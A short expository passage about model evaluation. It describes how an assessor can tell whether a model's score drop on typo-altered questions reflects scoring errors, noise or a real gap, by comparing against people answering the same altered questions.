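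An assessor can tell apart the explanations for a particular model's lower score. People can grade a sample of the answers to find scoring errors, and repeating identical prompts measures the noise. If a loss remains after accounting for both, the assessor can have people answer the same altered questions, which Romanou and colleagues did not do. If people also lose six points when half the words have typos, the model's six-point loss doesn't indicate that it understands less than they do.
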